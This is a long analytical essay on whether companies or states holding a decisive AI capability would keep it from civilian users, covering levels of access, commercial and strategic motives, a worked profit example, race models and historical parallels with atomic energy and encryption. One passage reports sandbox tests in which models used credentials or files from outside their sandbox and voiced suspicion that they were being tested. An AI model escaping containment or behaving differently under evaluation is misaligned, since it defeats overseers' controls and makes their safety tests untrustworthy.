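# Would the controllers of a decisive AI capability keep it from civilian users?

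## The question and the ways access can be limited

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, hand it to a government, sell it to customers it has checked, sell it to everyone, or publish it for download. For most models this is a commercial decision that also involves some safety work. The decision is different if the model is so far ahead of its rivals that whoever controls it could win a war with it, break into an opponent's networks at will, or build the next generation of AI before anyone else. The question is whether a company or state in that position would let ordinary people and firms use the model, and in what form.

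### What makes a capability decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", and defined it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the holder's situation, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

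A decisive capability here means an AI capability large enough to let its holder prevail over rivals in a contest that matters, such as a war or a cyber conflict. The capability need not be enough for world domination, because a controller faces much the same choice about civilian access if the system would settle only one such conflict.

A model that is only the best on the market falls well short of a decisive capability. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls Claude Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in the company's own test on 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities, Mythos rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Security teams will pay for that difference,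 but it seems unlikely that anyone would lose a conflict because of it.

To be decisive, a capability must be large enough, and its holder must also turn it into a lasting gain before a rival catches up. Leads currently look short. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that put the best freely downloadable models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. CyberScoop reported that in June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected restricted hacking capabilities to be broadly available within the year. A few months may still be enough if the capability compounds, which is why forecasters worry most about AI that speeds up AI research.

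### Who the controller is

The controller is whoever can in practice decide who uses a system, ordinarily the developer. The developer keeps the model's trained parameters, the weights, on servers it owns or rents, and users send requests through an interface. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this arrangement and explained that it requires the developer both to restrict what the system can be used for and to stop users from getting round the restriction by modifying or reverse engineering the system. A developer that does both can grant or refuse access to individual customers and withdraw it at short notice.

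A state's control is coarser. A government usually cannot run or adjust a company's model, but it can forbid, delay or compel. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1, the day after the government lifted them. Anthropic owned the models and kept them on the same servers throughout, but during the halt it no longer decided whether to offer access.

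The extent of this power is unsettled. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private releases. Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute or predetermined rule binds the executive when it penalises an AI company. Anthropic's draft bill would narrow the power a great deal. The Commerce Department could suspend a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and no other agency could suspend one.

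Most states are not controllers in any sense. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, is in the position of a customer. It has access to Mythos but uses it only on small datasets, because its officials are wary of sending sensitive data to a model on someone else's servers, The Indian Express reported in *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that allied defenders will need independent control of such capabilities as well as access to them.

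A civilian user is a person, firm or institution outside the developer and outside the military and intelligence services. This category is much wider than the general public, so a model can be closed to the public and already have many civilian users. It includes Mozilla, which used successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox, and CERT-In, an agency under India's IT ministry. It excludes the US National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence service. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations.

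### Degrees of access

Writers on AI stopped treating release as a choice between "open" and "closed" some time ago. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls that choice a false dichotomy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. These levels differ mostly in the technical means of access. To show who is left out, it is more useful to order the degrees of access by who gets in, starting with the narrowest group.

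1. Internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The edge is a little blurred, since one of the definitions that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects leaves room for a few outside experts. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models in this way for the cryptographic research it published in November 2026.
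2. State use only. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better AI than attackers have, describes an extreme case in which only developers and governments keep access. One of its model schemes has a government, or another owner, run a very capable system itself and carry out simulated attacks for other organisations as a service. Civilians would then get the findings without ever touching the model.
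3. Vetted access. The controller checks applicants and admits those it approves. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, to organisations that secure critical software.
4. A public version with safeguards. Anyone may use the model, but training and filters block certain uses while the underlying ability remains. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, and Fable is the version for the public.
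5. General availability. Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms can use the system, with the ability in question intact.
6. Open weights. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and from then on it cannot decide who uses the model. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release many of their models like this.

Companies call a model "generally available" whether or not safeguards limit what the public can do with it. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5.5 as generally available, but the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, so the public can buy the product without getting the ability that worries people.

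Releasing the weights openly is also the only step that a developer cannot undo. It can revoke an account on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. Solaiman cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. She also doubts that restricting downloads to approved researchers can work for long, since they share files with their colleagues.

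Within these degrees, a controller can also select users individually or by nationality. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program selects individually, taking applications from security professionals and sorting them into three tiers. An example of selection by nationality is Mythos 5.2, which went onto a special Amazon cloud in December for verified security teams in the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

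Limits by function can be very specific. Fable 5.2 refuses to write exploits (code that attacks a vulnerability), and blocked cyber requests go to an older, weaker model, which answers instead. Business customers who have never passed the verification program can still use Mythos 5.2, a strong model, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and checks whether they have been fixed.

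Access can also be delayed. The US executive order on new models asks companies to show them to the government before the public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so the state sees them first even if everyone gets them eventually. The simplest limit is a cap on how many requests a user can send through an interface. Price can limit access even to open weights. As Solaiman points out, ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run a large model, so a free download is of little use to someone who cannot afford the necessary machines.

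A model is rarely just restricted or unrestricted, because access can differ by user, function, timing and cost. Someone other than the developer can also set the terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that Solaiman, Shevlane and Seger's group all treat access as a developer's decision about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead.

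### Three motives for the same restriction

A controller may withhold a system to keep an advantage over its rivals, to prevent outsiders from misusing it, or because it is not confident that it can control the system at all. These reasons can look identical from outside, and writers on the subject often conflate them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), for example, combines two of them when it expects companies to reserve their best systems for applications "too strategically important or risky to expose externally". The distinction matters because each reason implies something different about when civilians would get access.

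A company may keep a model to itself to preserve an advantage, since a model that speeds up its research may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Selling access also lets rivals train weaker models on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names fear of distillation as one reason the leading American companies do not open even their older models. Another motive is to prevent misuse. Anthropic gave this reason for holding back Mythos Preview, which it said could greatly reduce the expertise needed to find and exploit weaknesses in common software.

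Whether a company can keep control of its model is a separate question from whether the public can use it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes risks that remain even when the public has no access: theft of the weights, misuse by the company's own employees, and a model that pursues goals nobody intended.

The first evidence to look for is therefore what happens inside the company. A controller that distrusts its system should cut back its own use and training along with everyone else's. If it shuts out customers but uses the model freely in its own research, it either does not have this worry or is not acting on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early December 2026 that the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to tighten security and safety, according to The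 Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Fear of misuse by customers does not explain a training delay very well, and a company concerned only with its lead would be unlikely to choose one. But tighter security also protects trade secrets, so the delay is not clear evidence of distrust.

Who gets access can also indicate why a developer limits it. The first partners for Mythos Preview included Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves, and a company that only wanted to keep its lead would have left them out. The reported NSA work complicates this, because the developer may be trying to prevent misuse while a government agency uses the same restricted model to gain an advantage over other states.

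The most informative evidence is probably what makes a restriction end. If the concern is misuse, access should widen as filters improve or as defenders finish their repairs. Consistent with this, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the concern is control, access should depend on tests of the model's behaviour. In one set of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The lower rate appears to favour relaxing restrictions, though it may be partly a response to the test itself, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested. A controller guarding an advantage would give these figures little weight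 and would widen access when a rival caught up.

Public statements do not fully settle companies' motives, because the same people can have both sincere safety concerns and commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' views on safety are genuinely held, and that their commercial position is also vulnerable. Companies may also limit access for a reason other than the three motives. One participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to hold back their largest models partly because serving them would not be economical.

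### What cases short of a decisive system can show

Nobody has shown any present AI system to be decisive. The closest candidate at the end of 2026 concerned encryption. A system that let its holder read a rival's protected messages could well decide a contest, and the holder would have good reason to keep it secret. On December 2 three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, but outsiders have to take that assessment on trust. A US official would not name the companies, and the importance of the findings remains unclear, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

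Even so, the episode is relevant to access. The companies privately told the government about findings that might have offensive value, and the government then urged agencies and businesses to strengthen their encryption without publishing what the companies had found. Cases like this can show who gets access from the controllers first, how long everyone else waits, and whether a rival's progress shortens the wait.

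Known cases are an imperfect guide to what would happen with a decisive capability. Companies release merely superior models partly for the sales revenue, but that revenue might be small compared with what a company could gain by using a decisive one itself. A government that leaves most releases alone would also have far more reason to step in. Solaiman notes that at the closed end of her scale of release, hardly anyone even inside the developer knows that the system exists. A controller that secretly kept a powerful system to itself would leave no case to study, so the known cases probably make release look more common than it is.

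## What a controller gains by withholding and by selling

A company can earn money by selling access to a model, or keep an advantage over its rivals by withholding it. Some parts of these gains grow quickly as the model becomes more capable while others hardly change, so the best policy for an ordinary model can be the wrong one for a decisive capability. Only the controller's own gains matter here, whether or not the rest of the world is better off.

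### What withholding is worth

The largest potential gain comes from using the model to build its successor. An AI that can write code and run experiments speeds up its owner's research, but winning a race requires being faster than rivals, and selling them the model speeds up their research too. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) therefore predicts that companies will keep more of their strongest systems internal as those systems get better at technical work. Forecasters such as Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research relied heavily on the same mechanism. It now matters to investors too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

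A developer can use a model for research and still sell access to it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and by the end of that month Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Research becomes a reason to withhold a model only if rivals would gain too much from using it, or if there is too little computing power for both research and customers.

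Companies are already short of computing power, and a chip that is answering a customer's question cannot train the next model at the same time. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the use of Claude at busy hours and priced Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6, which suggests that Mythos costs far more to run. Offering Mythos to a small group let the company add customers only as capacity allowed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers properly if it allocates its computing power badly, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports.

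Companies book much of this capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. They must pay for it whether or not customers use it, so using a chip for research costs them only the sales they give up. That cost is close to zero when demand is weak and high when customers want more capacity than the companies have.

Selling access also lets rivals distil a model, which means training their own models on its answers. A rival pays the ordinary price for each answer and saves much of the cost of working out how to produce it independently. Most developers also distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. In February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns by three Chinese companies to distil Claude, and OpenAI had made similar complaints before. The April article concludes that the surest protection is to deny distillers access altogether.

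That protection costs money, because distillers are paying customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists their share of Anthropic's revenue among the questions the company's amended filing left open. Distillers can learn only from what a model will output, so a developer can in principle block the one ability that matters and sell the rest, although distillers can probably still pick up some general reasoning skill from answers on any subject.

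Withholding a model does much less to prevent theft of its weights, and may make the model a better target. AI Frontiers points out that a foreign government that steals a model only after its public release stays months behind, while one that steals an unreleased model catches up immediately. The think tank RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, the highest of which should withstand the most capable attackers. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two.

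A controller can also gain from surprise. The ability to read an opponent's messages, for instance, lasts only until the opponent changes its encryption. If customers had the same model, some would find and repair the same flaws. Surprise also has commercial value. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) notes that someone who learns first that a market-moving technology has become feasible can profit by trading on the knowledge. The profit shrinks as others learn the same thing, so this gain is unusually sensitive to even a few outside users.

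### What release is worth

Sales pay for the next model, which is most companies' main reason to sell. Users also bring tasks that no internal tester would think of, and their complaints and the failures they run into show the developer what to fix. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may help even more with safety than with performance. Developers get frequent, objective evidence about whether a system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety.

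Openness also helps with recruitment. Bostrom argues that the ablest young researchers gain the most from showing off their work, so they prefer employers who let them publish. This supports publishing more than selling, since a company can sell a model while keeping its methods secret. But according to AI Frontiers, the strictest security, with networks cut off from the outside, would put off people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

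Early sales can also turn a short lead into a lasting market position. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, estimates that leads on AI benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months, while customers' costs of switching suppliers last longer. If a company waits, a rival may sign up the customers first. The strength of this effect is doubtful, because Anthropic warns that many of its large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers.

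A company can sometimes improve its position by selling its own applications while withholding the model they run on. Coding tools such as Cursor let businesses swap one developer's model for another's. If a developer withholds its model, the makers of these tools cannot easily build on it, and some of their customers may move to the developer's own product, such as Claude Code. The April article lists this as a gain from staggered release, along with less distillation and better control of scarce computing power.

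Partners are harder to shut out than ordinary customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A developer would take a considerable risk by keeping its best model from the firms that supply its chips and data centres.

Release can also make everyone harder to attack, including the controller. Banks, hospitals and software companies run systems that neither the developer nor the government can repair for them. If they get a strong model before attackers have an equal one, they can use the interval, which AI Frontiers calls an "adaptation buffer", to find and fix their own flaws. This is a reason to give defenders early access, but to make the model generally available only once the repairs are done or attackers have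 caught up anyway.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these gains add up. A company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 of them for research whether or not it sells the rest. (In a rough estimate of Anthropic's revenue, 22V Research (2026) likewise assumes that the company sells half its capacity to customers.) Each of the other 50 units earns $10m if it serves customers, or produces research worth $6m if the company uses it internally. Selling also helps rivals catch up, which shortens the company's lead by half a month. A month of lead is worth $300m, so the loss is $150m.

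If the company sells, it receives 50 × $10m, or $500m. If it withholds, it gets research worth 50 × $6m, or $300m, and keeps a lead worth $150m, for a total of $450m, so it should sell. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Situation | Value of selling | Value of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500m | $300m + $150m = $450m | Sell |
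| Research automation raises the inside value to $9m a unit | $500m | $450m + $150m = $600m | Withhold |
| A rival releases an equal model, so the lead is worth nothing | $500m | $450m | Sell |
| The rivalry also cuts the price to $8m a unit | $400m | $450m | Withhold |

Under the rule behind the table, the company should sell when 50 × (price − inside value) exceeds the value of the lead that selling gives away. A rival's progress pushes the company towards selling by destroying that lead, and towards withholding by driving down the price. Competition can therefore push either way, so anyone who claims that it forces companies to release their models, or to keep them secret, has to show which effect is larger.

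If the other starting numbers stay the same, withholding is more profitable than selling once a month of lead is worth more than $400m. With a decisive capability, a month of lead may be worth far more than that, because only one side can win a war during it. But the loss from selling also depends on how much lead it gives away. If the company could sell a version that gave away no lead, for instance because it had reliably blocked the critical ability, selling would be more profitable at the starting prices however valuable the lead was. A controller with a decisive capability therefore has good reason to look for ways to offer partial access before it shuts civilians out entirely.

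The example leaves out a good deal:

- The company can divide the 50 units, and its keenest customers would probably pay more than $10m for the first few.
- Misuse by customers would count against selling, and a model that the company cannot control would be dangerous inside as well.
- A government may forbid either choice.
- Research pays off later than sales do, and the sales may be what pays for the research.
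- The inside value stays at $9m after the rival catches up, although it might well rise, since the next lead would then go to whoever moved fastest.

### What a closer race does to safety

In his paper on openness, Bostrom examines whether openness is good for the world and expressly sets aside the private advantages to particular developers. He uses "openness" to mean putting source code and platforms into the public domain and publishing ideas freely. A company that sells answers through an interface but keeps the weights private is not open in this sense, so his conclusions apply to it only to the extent that its sales help rivals catch up.

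He expects openness to do mostly good in the short run, because it spreads useful technology at low cost. He is more worried about the last stage before superintelligent AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the race becomes closer. A leader that needs six more months to build and test its controls may lose its lead to someone less careful. It would also fall behind if it chose a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

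But openness makes it less likely that a small group captures all the benefits of advanced AI. It may also make developers less desperate to win, if they believe they would share in the gains even if they lost. Bostrom notes that a developer could be open early, when it gives up little by sharing, and close when the technology becomes dangerous, in which case its early openness was not a credible promise to share. For the same reason, a company's record of selling its ordinary models is weak evidence that it would sell a decisive one. Bostrom leans against openness about science and code in the late stages, but favours openness about safety methods and goals throughout.

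*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of close races mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

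Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team with safety level *s* and enmity *e* cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

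In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information makes the outcome worse. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and the chance of disaster in the two-team case with full enmity rises from 50% to 67%. A company could use this result to justify secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach agreements.

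The model describes how much effort teams put into safety. It leaves out access, customers, revenue and any way to copy a rival, so it cannot show whether racing leads a company to sell or to withhold. It does support the narrower claim that a team with a long lead can be careful without losing the race when all teams know their relative positions. Two further assumptions are that withholding an AI system would produce such a lead and that the leader would spend the extra time on safety.

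### Could a company afford to stop selling?

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 and amended a week later, lets outsiders estimate how much a leading developer depends on its customers. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3bn and spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure. That was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it had revenue of $16.96bn and spent about $10bn on computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter became a loss of $567m in the third, mainly because of $5bn of expensive short-term computing capacity. Customers therefore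 cover nearly all the company's running costs, including research.

Anthropic also has large savings. It held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It received about $79.4bn of the proceeds from its November stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale of shares raised another $26bn. These total about $237bn.

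Against that, Anthropic has to pay $69.8bn within twelve months under its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. Its other costs run at around $30bn a year if the third quarter is typical. On these rough figures, it could survive without customers for about two years. It could not do so indefinitely, because its commitments total $895.4bn and it owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. It would need to earn money from the model in some other way, such as by trading or discovering drugs.

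Shareholders could not easily stop Anthropic from trying to withhold a model. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and as a public benefit corporation the company has a legal duty to balance profit against the interests of the people it affects. After the listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise concerns safety, but the founders could use the same votes to withhold a model for advantage, although the company would then find it much harder to raise more money.

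OpenAI was more dependent on outside capital, at least in 2025, the last year for which audited figures are available. Its revenue was $13.07bn and its costs were $34bn, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. The figures come from a document reported on by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times, and OpenAI has not filed them with a regulator. Close to half the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Customers covered less than two fifths of its costs, so OpenAI needed investors even more than customers, though investors would presumably have given less money to a company with no sales.

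However, a company can withhold its newest model without stopping all sales. If it keeps selling the previous one, it loses only the customers who leave for something better. Open models are about four months behind the leading closed ones, so it might lose many customers quickly. But a company with a lead of a year or more could sell its second-best model and still have the best product on the market. A developer with a decisive capability is likely to be far ahead, so its need for revenue is a weak safeguard against withholding.

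### How a state's ledger differs

A state has tax revenue and does not need income from a model, but if it stops a company from selling one, it may have to replace the company's lost revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying it at a rate of nearly $70bn a year. A government that blocked those sales but wanted Anthropic to stay ahead of foreign rivals would have to find a comparable sum. Even a security-minded government therefore has a reason to permit sales, provided that they do not give away the capability itself.

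The state also has to handle harms that a company can partly ignore. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, the developer may face lawsuits and bad publicity, but the state has to deal with the shutdown. It therefore has stronger reasons than the company to restrict dangerous uses and to give defenders early access. But its intelligence services may want the flaws that defenders would fix to stay open. When a bank repairs a weakness in software that a foreign government also uses, the foreign government will probably get the repair too. A company has no such conflict unless it works for the intelligence services.

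A company sees a foreign customer mostly as a source of income, while a state may see the same customer as an ally whose loyalty is worth more than the fee, or as a channel through which a rival state gets the model. Refusing an ally also has a drawback, since allies who cannot rely on access have more reason to build independent systems.

A company and its own government can even want to hide things from each other. Bostrom observes that openness about capabilities makes nationalisation more likely, because the government can see when and where to step in. Sharing science and code makes it less likely, because the technology spreads among many developers and any one government has less to seize. So a company that wants to stay independent has a reason to keep quiet about a decisive capability even if it has no foreign rival to fear. Its government has the opposite interest, and AI Frontiers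 recommends that the US government require companies to disclose what their most capable internal systems can do.

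## Atomic energy, encryption and satellite navigation: how states opened military technologies to civilians

Long before AI, governments had to choose whether to keep a technology to themselves or share it. Atomic energy, public-key encryption and precise satellite navigation all began, at least in part, inside military or intelligence organisations, and civilians now use all three. A simple explanation is that a state opens a technology when rivals or outsiders have it anyway, civilians can do something valuable with it, and the armed forces can keep a separate advantage. This explanation fits satellite navigation well and the other two less well.

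### Atomic energy

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Of the three technologies, atomic energy came closest to a decisive capability, and Congress closed it off almost completely. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who already held such material lost title to it and received compensation.

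The Commission could still supply hospitals and laboratories with fissile material in quantities too small for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it for an undeclared purpose. This gave medicine and research vetted access, but it was no use to an electricity company. Before licensing an industrial use, the Commission had to report to the President on the likely social, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. With narrow exceptions, it also could not license any activity that created fissile material along the way, such as running an ordinary uranium reactor, which turns some of its fuel into plutonium.

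The rules on information were just as strict. Congress made all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power "restricted data" from the start, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it.

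Congress also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations, including allies, until it declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain and Canada had contributed technology and staff to the wartime bomb project, and the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the substantial rift with Britain that followed the ban.

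The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Britain, which had gone ahead alone partly because the Americans had shut it out, tested one in October 1952. Congress still left the system largely in place until 1954, which suggests that a rival's possession of the technology was not enough to open it. Another encyclopedia entry, *Atomic Energy Acts*, gives more weight to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, after which extreme secrecy no longer served much purpose and the United States needed allies more.

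In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the American nuclear regulator, Walker and Wellock (2010) argue that the Cold War first led the United States to close atomic energy to civilians and then to open it. By the early 1950s, officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would be first to build useful nuclear power stations. Thomas Murray, one of the Atomic Energy Commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race. Private firms also told Congress they could make no progress without access to atomic energy data. But forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for reactors, so the urgency came mostly from the rivalry.

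President Eisenhower argued for opening atomic energy to civilians in his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953. He described the horror of nuclear war and proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. The following year, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that ended the government's monopoly on technical data and let private companies own reactors. Companies needed a permit to build a reactor, then a licence to load fuel and operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission judged each application separately and granted building permits before applicants had settled every safety question, because nobody yet knew enough to write general standards.

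Companies needed more than legal access. Reactors cost far more than coal plants, and an accident could have ruined their owners. In January 1955 the Commission offered to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, to subsidise further research by the companies, and to waive for seven years its charges on the fuel it lent them. By August, five companies or consortia had announced plans to build. This pleasantly surprised the Commission, but its overseers in Congress thought it was too slow. In 1956 two Democrats proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected the idea. In about two years the government had gone from forbidding private reactors to subsidising them, but few companies had accepted its offer.

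The state kept control of the parts of atomic energy that mattered most for war. It owned the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the 1954 Act left the rules on making and holding weapons substantially unchanged. In that Act, the U.S. Congress (1954) also kept separate offences for communicating, receiving and tampering with Restricted Data. The Commission had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock judge that these duties were incompatible and that the Commission gradually lost public trust because it gave safety a low priority. A government that both uses a powerful AI system and decides who else may have it could face the same problems.

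### Encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. An army with thousands of radios needed an enormous number of keys, and strangers could not communicate securely. Public-key encryption removed the need to share a key beforehand, in part by letting two people agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send.

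Here is an example with small numbers. Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime number 11 and the base 2. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2³, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11, which is 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. Both now have the number 4, which neither of them sent. To find it, an eavesdropper who has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 must work out one of the secret powers. That is quick with numbers this small, but no one has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the prime is hundreds of digits long and well chosen.

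The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had the idea first. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) recounts that James Ellis, a GCHQ mathematician, was inspired by an unknown researcher at the American company Bell Telephone Laboratories. During the Second World War, this researcher had suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could remove it because he knew what he had added. Ellis saw that the receiver could take part in the encryption, so the two sides might not need a shared secret. He wrote up the idea in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974, which is the one in the example above. An O'Reilly textbook dates their internal reports to between 1970 and 1976.

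GCHQ withheld this from everyone outside the intelligence world, including British banks and companies. It needed no new law because its staff were already bound to secrecy. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers who knew nothing of the British work, published the idea of public-key encryption together with what was essentially Williamson's method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then devised a version of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* records that GCHQ did not claim credit until December 1997. It released Ellis's two original papers only in 2016, according to the mathematics blog The Aperiodical. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the discoveries had been made in parallel.

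GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but this delayed civilians by only about three. The agency could withhold its own documents, but it could not stop mathematicians elsewhere from reaching the same result, which required neither uranium nor satellites. The episode is also a rare known case of successful concealment, and historians know about it only because the agency eventually chose to publish.

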